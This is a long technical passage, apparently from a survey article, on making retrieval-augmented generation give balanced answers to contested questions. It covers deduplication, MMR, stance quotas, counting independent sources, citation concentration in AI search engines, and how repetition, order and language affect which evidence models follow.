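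Brouillette and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to repetition. They argue that chunks of one long text overlap in content and repeated searches fetch the same material, whereas studies that found no benefit used cleaner pools. Their experiments show that repetition can reverse the result, but neither of the other two studies measured the share of near-duplicates in its pools. The passages that Adaptive-RAG retrieved for HotpotQA already had a Vendi score of 5.21, well above the two pieces of evidence needed. The papers may have measured similarity differently, but this suggests that repetition isn't the whole explanation and that the extra model calls also matter.

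Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested repetition using documents that each contained the answer, so repeating one couldn't leave the answer out. They used 1,900 questions about invented events, which a model couldn't answer from its training, and checked beforehand that GPT-4o could answer correctly from each document alone. They then gave four smaller models up to five exact copies of one document, five paraphrases of it, or five documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedia entries.

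Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, 71.6% with five paraphrases and 87.8% with five documents in different genres. Across the four models, using five genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points. The benefit remained with only documents that did not state the answer in the expected words.

Part of the gain may come from including an easier document. Every set of five genres included an encyclopedia entry. Llama-3.1-8B was right 84.6% of the time with a single encyclopedia entry, compared with 61.9% with a single social media post (about 550 questions each, from a set of 2,756). The study supports replacing copies with independent documents that also contain the answer. It doesn't show that MMR would find such documents, and the facts were uncontested, so no document represented an opposing side.

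### Different words and different positions

Chen and Choi tested MMR on contested questions by reranking the top 100 passages from each retriever. They used BERDS to check whether five passages covered every perspective.

| Collection and retriever | Every perspective covered, original ranking | Every perspective covered, with MMR | Passages supporting a perspective, original ranking | Passages supporting a perspective, with MMR |
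|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 18.8% | 18.7% |
| Wikipedia, DPR | 6.2% | 6.1% | 17.3% | 16.6% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 15.5% | 30.9% | 27.9% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7% | 25.4% | 46.1% | 45.4% |
| Sphere, DPR | 3.9% | 2.6% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.6% | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.6% | 21.2% | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4% | 26.6% | 50.5% | 49.3% |

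Coverage improved in four of the eight settings, by at most 2.9 percentage points, and precision fell in all eight. The best result, Contriever on Sphere, almost equalled the 33.7% that the same retriever reached with generated perspectives, without requiring a language model to write queries. But for two-thirds of the questions, the retrieved passages still missed at least one perspective.

Chen and Choi also applied MMR lightly. They tried five values of λ between 0.5 and 0.99 on a separate set of questions and kept the best for each setting, which was 0.95 or 0.99 in seven of the eight settings and 0.75 in the other. Values of λ aren't directly comparable between systems that scale their scores differently, but the best values consistently kept results close to the original ranking. Chen and Choi suggest that the gains were limited because passages with dissimilar meanings don't always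 express different perspectives.

The reverse problem, in which opposing passages have similar meanings, can be much worse. When Brouillette and colleagues tested how well systems retrieve the best counterargument to a given argument, relevance ranking scored 38.3 out of 100 and MMR at λ = 0.5 scored 0.2. They explain that the right counterargument is close to the query, so any preference for variety excludes it. They ran this test only once, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

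Difference in wording is a poor measure of difference in position. Different arguments for a car ban look varied even though they all take the same side. Two studies of data from the same air monitors can reach opposite conclusions in nearly the same words and so look like duplicates.

MMR is likely to work better for objections that raise a new subject than for those that dispute a claim already made. A passage about shops losing trade differs from one about pollution in both subject and position, so MMR may well select it. A study that found no fall in pollution differs only in position, so it is more likely to be left out. The evidence set could then include objections about other effects of the ban but none to the claim about cleaner air.

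For a contested question, a developer would do better to remove copies first and then choose among the remaining passages by relevance and stance. Removing copies helps a little on its own. With one copy of the press release instead of six, the car-ban pool has 15 passages, five of them opposing. A random choice of five would miss all the opposing passages about 8% of the time, down from 19%.

A program that deletes every passage with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to another may delete counter-evidence. The drug-trial reports mentioned earlier, for example, exceeded that threshold despite their different details. The program can safely delete exact copies, but before it deletes near-copies, a stronger model should check whether the differences include a "not", a number or a conclusion.

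## Setting quotas for positions and limits on sources

Choosing passages that differ in content adds a missing position only by chance. A developer can control the result more directly by reserving places in the evidence set for each position or limiting how many places one source can take. The system then has to identify each passage's position and source, and mistakes in either can undo the benefit.

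### Asking a retriever for one side

One option is to ask the retriever for each side in turn and rely on it to tell them apart. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, tested whether retrievers can do this. Their benchmark, PIR (perspective-aware information retrieval), reworks six existing datasets into 7,494 queries. Each query combines a root, such as "It should be allowed to have military recruitment in schools", with a perspective, such as "find a claim that opposes the argument". Every root has at least two perspectives, each with its own correct passage. The main score is:

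p-recall@k = average over roots of (perspectives whose correct passage is in the top k / perspectives tested)

If a retriever finds the supporting passage in its top five but misses the opposing one, that root scores 0.5. The best retriever, a version of the sentence-comparison model SimCSE, averaged 44.3% across the six datasets. Keyword search averaged 35.8%, and Contriever averaged 4.9%.

The researchers also searched with the roots alone and found that balancing the corpus was not enough to balance the results. The collection of arguments had equal numbers of supporting and opposing passages, yet 55% to 66% of the relevant passages that the retrievers found were supporting (the source of the 58.5% average mentioned at the start). In a news collection with equal numbers of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing media, every retriever returned right-wing articles most often.

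Zhao and colleagues suspect that the few words stating a perspective have too little influence on a query's embedding. Their remedy, perspective-aware projection, adjusts the query's embedding q using p, the embedding of the perspective's words:

adjusted query = q − (q · p / |p|²) × p

If q is (0.6, 0.8) and p is (1, 0), the adjusted query is (0, 0.8), which has nothing left in the direction of p. It isn't obvious why this should make a search more sensitive to the perspective. The gain was small, with the average rising from 44.3% to 46.0%, or to 46.4% when the researchers also adjusted the passages. Simply adding the embeddings of the root and the perspective gave 45.8%.

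In a test on 30 topics, GPT-3.5 Turbo used the retrieved passages to write essays for an assigned side. With ordinary retrieval, the correlation between the essays' sentiment and the assigned side was about zero (−0.02). It was 0.21 with the adjusted queries and passages, and 0.39 with the correct passages. The test was small, and sentiment is a crude measure of stance, since an essay against recruitment in schools can use cheerful language. Still, the correlation was far from perfect even with the correct passages. A developer who needs a fixed number of passages from each side can't rely on the retriever alone.

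### Placing articles on a political scale

Another approach gives each document political coordinates and picks documents that are far apart. *PRISM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built such coordinates for American news without asking anyone to label individual articles. It gave each article its outlet's left-to-right rating from the organisation AllSides. It then grouped articles on similar subjects and kept large groups whose ratings had a high variance as controversial topics. Four articles have a variance of 1 if two are rated −1 and two are rated 1, and a variance of 0 if all four have the same rating.

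A language model then described the left-wing and right-wing positions on each topic. On American health-care funding, for example, the left-wing description mentions more money for public health, and the right-wing one mentions cost control and private insurance. The researchers trained a second model to score how well an article matches each description. The article's coordinate for a topic is its right-wing score minus its left-wing score, or zero if the topic isn't important to the article.

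When Sun and colleagues used these coordinates to diversify search results, the articles came from a politically wider range of outlets than those found by competing methods at the same level of relevance. In a separate test on one dataset, a classifier using the coordinates predicted articles' political ratings with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the next best method. But in both training and testing, each article was given its outlet's rating, so a model could score well by recognising a newspaper's style. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may confuse an article's topic with its stance, and they tested it only on English-language news from American media.

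A left–right scale also suits some disputes better than others. A conservative shopkeeper and a left-wing disability campaigner might both oppose a car ban, so one article from each would look diverse on a political scale but cover only one side of the dispute.

### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang and colleagues, whose experiment with accurate but one-sided documents appeared earlier, label each passage's stance towards the question itself. Their system sits between the retriever and the language model, and neither needs to change. It works as follows:

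1. The retriever returns its 50 best documents, and a classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
3. If the top 20 contain too few of any kind, it looks further down, as far as rank 50.
4. If places are still empty, it fills them with the highest-ranked remaining documents, whatever their stance.
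5. An added instruction warns the model that the documents may be unbalanced. It tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and to reflect any real disagreement.

The classifier is RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, with 355 million parameters. Yang and colleagues started from a version trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, then trained it further on documents labelled by stance. They tested it only on topics it hadn't seen in training. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, was 0.889 out of 1. Labelling 20 documents took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the main model needed to write an answer.

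The test used 210 questions on 42 contested topics. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and GPT-5 mini labelled each one as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1). The table gives the average when one-sided documents made up 18.9% of the debate documents on a topic.

| Documents and instructions given to the model | Extra documents all supporting | Extra documents all opposing |
|---|---|---|
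| Top five by relevance | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five by relevance, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quotas | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quotas, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quotas produced most of the improvement. The instruction alone helped much less, probably because a model can't weigh documents it never received. With both the quotas and the instruction, the result was +0.024 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to +0.113), so a small lean may remain. When one-sided documents made up only 6.4% of the total, the improvement could have been due to chance.

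The full method also worked with four other models. With extra supporting documents, their scores, which had ranged from +0.318 to +0.495, fell to between +0.045 and +0.063. With extra opposing documents, three of the four clearly improved. The exception, Gemma 4, had leaned only slightly to begin with.

A score near zero is right only if the questions are open. On a set of settled questions, the correct score might be close to +1 or −1, and a method that pulled it towards zero would create false balance. One-sided answers can also cancel out in the average. If 105 answers supported their propositions and 105 opposed them, the score would be zero even though every answer was one-sided. A developer should also count the answers that cover both sides.

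### Quotas compared with varied selection

Yang and colleagues compared their quotas with MMR and with a random choice of five from the top 20 documents. None of these runs used the added instruction. The last two columns show how many of the five documents, on average, were one-sided documents the researchers had added.

| Selection method | Score, extra supporting | Score, extra opposing | Added documents in the five, extra supporting | Added documents in the five, extra opposing |
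|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| Random | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Quotas | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

MMR selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the quotas did, yet its answers leaned further when those documents were opposing. MMR can replace one opposing document with another that uses different words. With extra supporting documents, the difference between MMR and the quotas was small and could be due to chance. The quotas also had the advantage of searching down to rank 50 when a category had too few documents, while the other two methods had to choose from the top 20.

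The researchers also tested the full method when nobody had added anything. GPT-5.4 rated answers to the same 210 questions on five-point scales without knowing which system had written them. Coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 and relevance from 4.72 to 4.88, while accuracy and support from sources barely changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also gave the full method higher average scores, with the largest gain in coverage. They agreed on which answer was better overall only 60% of the time, so their ratings are better evidence of an average improvement than of which answer is better in a particular case. Because the full method combines the quotas with the instruction, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

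### When the classifier is wrong

Most of the classifier's mistakes came from confusing support with opposition. It recognised neutral documents much better (an F1 of 0.97, against about 0.85 for each side), perhaps partly because all of them came from Wikipedia. When one-sided documents were added, 23% to 31% of questions had at least one mislabelled document among the five chosen.

One question was whether people prefer digital voting methods. The system selected two documents as opposing voting machines, but both supported them. They argued for machines with a paper trail by attacking online voting, and the classifier detected the harsh language but not its target. The model received four supporting documents, one neutral one and none opposing. The quotas made matters worse by raising the number of added one-sided documents from three to four. A passage that argues for a car ban by calling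 congestion charges a failure could cause the same mistake.

Under the full method, answers to questions with wrongly labelled documents were not clearly more slanted on average, but the groups were small and the confidence intervals wide. The experiment also covered only English, one retriever and one source of questions, and a language model wrote the added documents. A classifier trained on tidy debate texts may do worse on forum posts or on company files that never state a position outright.

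A developer can catch some errors by having a stronger model check the few passages that the quotas select. The developer should name the exact proposition in the prompt and ask what the passage concludes about it, because asking about general tone would repeat the error in the voting example.

### Counting sources instead of pages

The quotas don't account for copies. If two of the six press-release reprints in the car-ban pool ranked highest, they would fill both supporting places, and the case for the ban would rest on a single source. Counting the press release once changes the pool from 12 supporting and five opposing passages to seven supporting and five opposing.

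Repetition can be summarised as an effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared share of passages from each source)

On the supporting side, the press release accounts for half of the 12 passages and each of the other six sources for one-twelfth. The squares of these shares add up to 0.25 + 6/144, or about 0.29, so the passages are equivalent to about 3.4 equally represented sources. After the developer removes the copies, the remaining seven passages count as seven sources.

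Search results often include copies of the same source. *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision* (2026), an evaluation of AI tools for academic research, describes sources with identical content at different web addresses. You.com returned 82 sources, of which 23 remained after screening for duplicates. Screening cut ChatGPT's sources from 17 to nine, while Perplexity lost three of 71 and Consensus had no duplicates.

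A common precaution is to limit the number of passages from any one website, but this wouldn't catch the press release if its six reprints were on six different sites. It would also treat PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers by many independent teams, as a single source, and it would do the same with Reddit, where thousands of people write under one web address.

The limit should therefore apply to whoever produced the information. For a press release, that is the organisation that issued it, and for a scientific finding, the team that collected the data. A program can find some of the documents that share an origin by looking for long runs of shared text, a common author or a citation to the same study. The system can keep the original, or the most complete version if it can't find the original, and record how many copies it removed.

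It is harder to tell whether sources are independent when people or language models have rewritten the text. Ten articles based on one press release may share no sentences, so a text comparison would count them as ten sources. On important topics, somebody has to trace the main claims back to their origin by hand.

### Which sources AI search engines cite

Zhang, Ye and colleagues sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing (*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, 2025). The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a traditional results page. But 37% of the websites in the study appeared only in the AI engines' results, and the AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly across sites. Their sources were no more credible or politically neutral than those of the traditional engines.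 An AI engine can therefore use a wide range of websites overall while showing each user very few.

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang (2025) studied 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news sites. The 20 most-cited outlets accounted for 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, with Reuters alone at 22.8%. The top 20 accounted for 31.9% of news citations from Google's models and 28.5% from Perplexity's.

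He also measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every site gets the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a few sites get nearly all of them. The index is a poor target for developers because it can rise when a system cites more outlets. A system that cites two outlets five times each has an index of 0. If it also cites five new outlets once each, the index rises to 0.38. In the study, Perplexity had a higher index than Google (0.77 against 0.69) partly because it cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881.

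In a later audit, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of all cited sites received only one. Of the pages the researchers could read, a detection program classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

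These shares may be too low, because the program missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. It made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. The shares also depend heavily on the questions chosen. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which used different prompts, classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

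A pool with many AI-written pages can contain far fewer independent sources than it appears to, because such pages are easy to produce in large numbers and several may draw on the same few originals. AI authorship alone doesn't make a page wrong or one-sided. Allaham and Diakopoulos point to a related trade-off in which an engine that draws on thousands of rarely cited sites offers more variety, but the quality of those sites is harder to check.

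Outside audits are also limited by their reliance on displayed citations, which *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns are not a complete record of what a system retrieved. Developers auditing their own product should use its saved candidate pools and evidence sets instead.

### Choosing sources by rating, country or quality

Some developers may want to set a mix of outlets, such as equal numbers from the left and the right, but the result depends on how the outlets were rated. Kai-Cheng Yang used ratings based on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to American voter records. A site scores −1 if mostly Democrats share its links and +1 if mostly Republicans do. These ratings describe an outlet's audience, whereas AllSides uses expert assessments of the outlet itself.

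By the audience measure, 14.5% to 26.3% of each company's news citations went to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to 1.2% went to right-leaning ones. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets. He describes this as a pronounced liberal bias. The figures don't show how much suitable material each group of outlets had published on the questions, so the imbalance could come from how sources were selected or from what was available to cite. In PIR's balanced collection, retrievers leaned right.

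A rule based on news ratings would also not apply to most of the evidence, because 91% of the citations were to sites other than news outlets. Users are unlikely to point out a poor mix. In 1,534 comparisons between pairs of answers, people's preferences were not significantly associated with either the political leaning or the quality of the cited news outlets.

An outlet's political rating is a poor indicator of the stance of a particular passage. Suppose 70% of articles about car bans in left-leaning papers support a ban, and 70% of those in right-leaning papers oppose one. A system that picks two articles at random from each group will get two supporting and two opposing only about 42% of the time. About 9% of the time, all four will take the same side. To balance positions on the ban, the system has to determine each article's stance from its text.

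Limits by country or language are more clearly useful when the question depends on local experience. Zhao and colleagues searched for news from named countries in a collection with equal numbers of articles from each. Around 80% of the top five results came from the right country for Colombia and Brazil, but only around 20% did for France and Guatemala. Kai-Cheng Yang describes a study of the run-up to Taiwan's 2024 election, in which Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources whatever the language of the question. A resident asking about car bans could learn more from Spanish or Italian reports on cities that have tried them than from five English articles about the idea. The system would need to search in those languages, since it can't use a quota to select pages that the retriever never found.

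Quality ratings of whole sites are a convenient first filter before applying any quota, but they have gaps. The ratings in the news study covered 71.5% of the news sites and 80.8% of the news citations. Excluding every unrated site would remove small local papers along with unreliable sites, and a local paper may be the only one that interviewed the shopkeepers. It is better to check unrated pages more closely than to reject them automatically.

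### Fair shares over many answers

Research on fair ranking asks whether equally useful documents get an equal chance of being seen. An ordinary retriever returns the same top five every time someone asks the same question, so a document in sixth place never reaches the model even if it is just as useful. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested a remedy that varies the ranking at random. The chance of choosing a document next is proportional to:

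exp(score^α)

The researchers scale the scores between 1 and 2, and α controls the randomness. If two documents score 2 and 1.8, the first beats the second 55% of the time when α is 1, and 99.6% of the time when α is 4.

Kim and Diaz tested 12 RAG systems on seven personalisation tasks, such as writing a headline in the style of a journalist's earlier work. Near-random rankings usually made the results worse. Moderate randomness often left the results no worse and sometimes improved them, perhaps because it removed a distracting document or brought in a useful one that the fixed ranking had missed.

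This kind of fairness applies to sources over many requests, so any single answer can still be one-sided. If the system chose five passages from the car-ban pool at random, every passage would get equal exposure in the long run, but about one resident in five would get an answer based on no opposing passages. Once a quota has guaranteed each side its places, random ranking is useful for sharing those places among passages that take the same side.

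The order of the evidence may matter as well. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) reports a small study in which a system chose five biographies of men and women to answer questions about leading figures in a field. Higher-ranked biographies counted as getting more exposure. A rule that aimed to give women about half of the five places raised their share of exposure from 12.5% to only 29.2%, partly because it could place them near the bottom. A second method tracked exposure as it built the list and reached 52.3%. However, the share of people in the answers who were correctly cited from the supplied biographies fell from 86.5% to 61.0%.

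The two-two-one quota can produce a similar imbalance. With a common discount of 1 / log₂(rank + 1), two supporting passages in first and second place get 55% of the exposure, while two opposing passages in fourth and fifth get 28%. Kim and Diaz instead assume that a model pays equal attention to every passage it receives. A developer can avoid choosing between these assumptions by randomising the order of the selected passages for each request.

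### Empty places and third positions

Yang and colleagues couldn't fill the quotas in ten of 420 cases, always because the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50. In one of these cases, a question about selling birth control over the counter, the top 20 contained 11 supporting documents and nine opposing ones. The unfilled neutral place went to a third supporting document, and the answer supported over-the-counter sales.

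A missing neutral passage does little harm if its place stays empty, but a missing side is more serious. If the search finds no opposing passages, the rule gives their places to the next-ranked results, without any indication to the model that the category was empty. The system should give the model a note such as "The search found no passages opposing the ban among 50 results", so that it can describe the gap instead of implying that the sources agree.

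The two-two-one quota also assumes that a question has two sides. A classifier might label a passage in favour of banning cars only during shopping hours as supporting, opposing or neutral. With three listed positions and five places, the system can reserve one place for each position and fill the other two by relevance. If there are seven positions, it needs a larger evidence set, or someone has to merge positions that make similar recommendations. The system can also list the remaining positions in a sentence if it has a source for them.

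Quotas for positions can conflict with limits on sources. If a traders' association wrote both of the best opposing passages, a limit of one passage per organisation removes the second, and the next opposing passage might be much weaker. The developer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. On a question of fact, it is usually better to leave the quota unfilled. On a question of values, a second passage from the same organisation may explain the position better than a brief comment from another source.

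### Groups that manufacture a side

Quotas stop a side from gaining extra places by publishing more pages, but they don't control which pages fill that side's places. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about one of the five documents was an added one even with quotas, so a campaign could still crowd out better arguments for its own side.

Quotas increase the reward for publishing pages that promote a position with little real support. Suppose two of the 20 passages in a pool deny that car exhaust harms health. Proportional selection would give them half of one of the five places in the evidence set, but the two-two-one quota could give them two. A company or campaign group would then need only a couple of plausible pages to get 40% of the evidence set.

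A list of positions drawn up in advance by people who know the dispute is the best protection against anyone publishing pages to get places reserved for their position, because a new page doesn't add a position to the list. The developer can also require at least two independent sources before reserving places for a position, and check who funds them, since an industry can pay for several organisations with different names.

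Strict rules of this kind disadvantage people with few resources. The market traders who need to unload at dawn may have produced one leaflet between them, while a car manufacturer can pay for several reports. A reasonable exception is to give one place to a position with a single credible source, and have the answer name that source and say that the search found no one else expressing the view.

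## Whether the model uses balanced evidence evenly

A quota fixes how many passages from each side the model receives, but the model may still use one side much more than the other. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) found across 452 topics that answers tended to lean further to one side when the retrieved passages did. But even when the passages are balanced, the model's training, repeated passages, and the order and wording of the passages can all tilt the answer.

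### What the model would have answered anyway

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested several of these influences with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" The dataset contains 15,058 documents, with an average of 4.5 supporting "yes" and 4.7 supporting "no" per question.

Four models answered questions first without documents and then with all the documents for each question. They changed their answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Evenly divided evidence gives little reason to switch, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a user who wants a yes or no on a contested question will usually get the answer the model would have given without searching.

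The documents tended to affect larger models' answers less. Naphade gave 100 questions to ten Llama and Qwen models and measured how far the documents shifted the probability of "yes". On the fitted curve, the shift falls from 18 percentage points at one billion parameters to about 12 at 70 billion, although individual models vary widely around it. A developer should therefore also run the test questions without documents to see which answer the model is already more likely to give.

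### Repetition and independent evidence

Naphade then took 200 questions and gave the models only documents that opposed their first answers, up to ten at a time. The documents came from different web pages in one version of the test and were all paraphrases of a single page in the other.

| Model | Changed its answer, different documents | Changed its answer, paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
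| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Ten paraphrases of one page changed more answers than independent pages did, even though they contain no more evidence than the page itself. In the detailed results for Llama, independent pages changed more answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases changed more as the number grew. Some of the gap may be due to length, because GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, whereas a program can generate any number of paraphrases. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference to their answers.

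The models were harder to sway when they already had one passage from each side. In that test, Llama responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to the paraphrases. So including an opposing passage gives some protection against the six reprints in the car-ban pool, but leaving them in is still risky.

### The order of the passages

When the evidence set had one passage for each side, models were more likely to keep their first answer if the passage supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5 percentage points. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite effect, with models relying more on whichever statement came last, just before the question.

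Both results may have occurred because the model favoured the passage closest to the question. Naphade's standard prompt puts the question above the documents, so the first document is nearest to it. A developer can't assume that a particular position is safe without testing the prompt in use.

Naphade recommends shuffling the passages but didn't measure the benefit. Shuffling prevents the order from always favoring the same side, but each user still gets an answer based on one order. For an important question, the system could write the answer twice, with the order reversed the second time, and compare the conclusions. If they differ, the answer should say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Doing this for every question would double the computation needed to write answers, which is hard to justify for an effect of a few percentage points.

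### Relevance and signs of quality

GroupQA extends ConflictingQA, a dataset that Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* to find out why a model follows one passage and not another. They gave a model two passages with opposite answers to the same question, in both orders, and recorded which answer it chose. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that passage's answer. If a passage about shops losing trade faced five supporting passages in both orders and the model sided with it three times out of ten, its win rate would be 30%.

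The researchers then had a language model edit the passages. Adding an opening line that quoted the question and said the text was about it raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a more objective tone had no effect or lowered it, although earlier studies found that people consider such features when judging whether a web page is credible.

Repeating the user's words can therefore make the retriever more likely to select a passage and the model more likely to follow it. If a resident asks about "banning cars", the model could follow a campaign leaflet that uses that phrase rather than a careful study of "access restrictions", even when a quota ensures that both are retrieved.

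These results come from models that are now old, and the pattern was weaker in GPT-4, the most capable of them. The passages also had no information about who published them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) more recently tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, with each fact attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. So models respond to some signs of credibility when the system supplies them, but a statement from an official source can still be false.

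### Passages in other languages

A system may search foreign reports for local experience of car bans, find it, and then make little use of it. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) tested this in *Faux Polyglot* with 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic about an invented festival and an invented war. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't draw on their training.

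On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the question, whereas an equal mix of the five languages would give 20%. The researchers then skipped retrieval and gave models two documents, usually in different languages. The answers drew mainly on a document in the question's language 42% of the time and on one in another language 30% of the time. Only 9% drew on both, and the rest matched neither closely. When neither document was in the question's language, the models used English documents most and Arabic ones least.

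Reserving a place for a Spanish or Italian report therefore doesn't ensure that it will influence the answer. A developer could translate every passage into the language of the question before the model reads it, then check whether the model uses the foreign reports more. Translation can introduce errors, so the system should keep the original text for checking citations.

### One entry for each position

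Schuster and colleagues' experiment also shows why it helps to merge passages that say the same thing. They gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and from social media users, the least trusted kind of source, and measured how far repeating the users' claim moved the models towards it.

| How the model saw the social media version | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
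|---|---|
| Two separate entries from different users | 33.9 |
| Two separate entries from the same user | 30.0 |
| One entry naming both users | 6.2 |

Printing one user's statement twice had nearly as much effect as adding a second user, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. Combining the two users' statements into one entry removed most of the effect, even though the entry still showed that two users had made the statement.

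An instruction to ignore repetition and consider who was speaking helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking of sources. That fits the earlier result that a balancing instruction does less than changing the documents. Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without repeats. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which users of commercial models seldom have.

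The same idea extends to whole positions. A system can group the passages by the answer they support, merge repeated claims within each group, and list the independent sources under each claim. In the car-ban example, the model would read one entry on cleaner air and one on lost trade, with the press release counted once under cleaner air. Each entry should keep any differences in date, place or result, because two studies that agree in general may disagree about the size of the effect.

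The Astute RAG method groups the retrieved documents and the model's existing knowledge by whether they agree, then answers from the most reliable group. This works when only one answer is right. When several answers are valid, choosing a single group discards the other valid answers, as the results in the table below show.

### Separate readers who then debate

Another way to stop a common position from drowning out a rare one is to have a separate copy of the model read each passage. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, call their version MADAM-RAG. It works as follows:

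1. Each reader answers the question from its own passage, without seeing the others.
2. An aggregator, which is another copy of the model, compares the answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. Each reader sees the joint answer and explanation, and either keeps or revises its own.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or stops when no reader changes its answer.

In the car-ban example, the reader with the shopkeepers' passage would report lost trade even if the other four readers reported benefits. With five passages and three rounds, the system calls the model up to 18 times instead of once.

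The researchers tested it on three datasets. In FaithEval, each question has one right answer, and some documents have been altered to support a wrong one. AmbigDocs has questions with several right answers, usually because different people or things share a name. RAMDocs, which the researchers built, combines both problems and adds irrelevant documents. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong one.

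| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, all documents in one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents in one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

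MADAM-RAG improved every score, but by only two or three percentage points on RAMDocs, the most realistic of the three. In a further test with Llama, each question had two right answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the support became more uneven, Llama's score when given all the documents in one prompt fell by up to eight points. Wang and colleagues report that the score fell less with MADAM-RAG.

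The datasets don't include disputes over values. When two documents give different birth years for Michael Jordan because one is about the basketball player and the other about a professor, the aggregator only has to distinguish the two people. That approach doesn't work for a dispute over a car ban, because supporters and opponents disagree about the same ban. A debate designed to discard poorly supported answers might push a lone reader to drop a minority position, and the aggregator did tend to leave out slightly more right answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones. On a contested question, the developer should instruct the aggregator to keep every position on the developer's list that passed the quality check, whether or not the other readers agree.

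### A graph of support and attack

A third approach takes the final judgement away from the language model. In *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), the model only labels how the passages relate to a factual claim and to each other. A fixed formula then determines whether the claim is true.

The system removes irrelevant passages and draws a link from each remaining passage to the claim, marked as support or attack. It also links passages that support or contradict each other. The claim and every passage start with a base score b of 0.5, and the system updates all their strengths together until they settle:

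E = total strength of supporters − total strength of attackers

strength = b + (1 − b) × h(E) − b × h(−E)

Here h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) when x is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two passages support the claim that a car ban cleans the air and one attacks it. Without links between the passages, each keeps a strength of 0.5, so E = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the supporting passages also support each other and the third contradicts both, the supporting passages rise to about 0.55, the attacking passage falls to about 0.23, and the claim rises to about 0.71. The system labels a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5.

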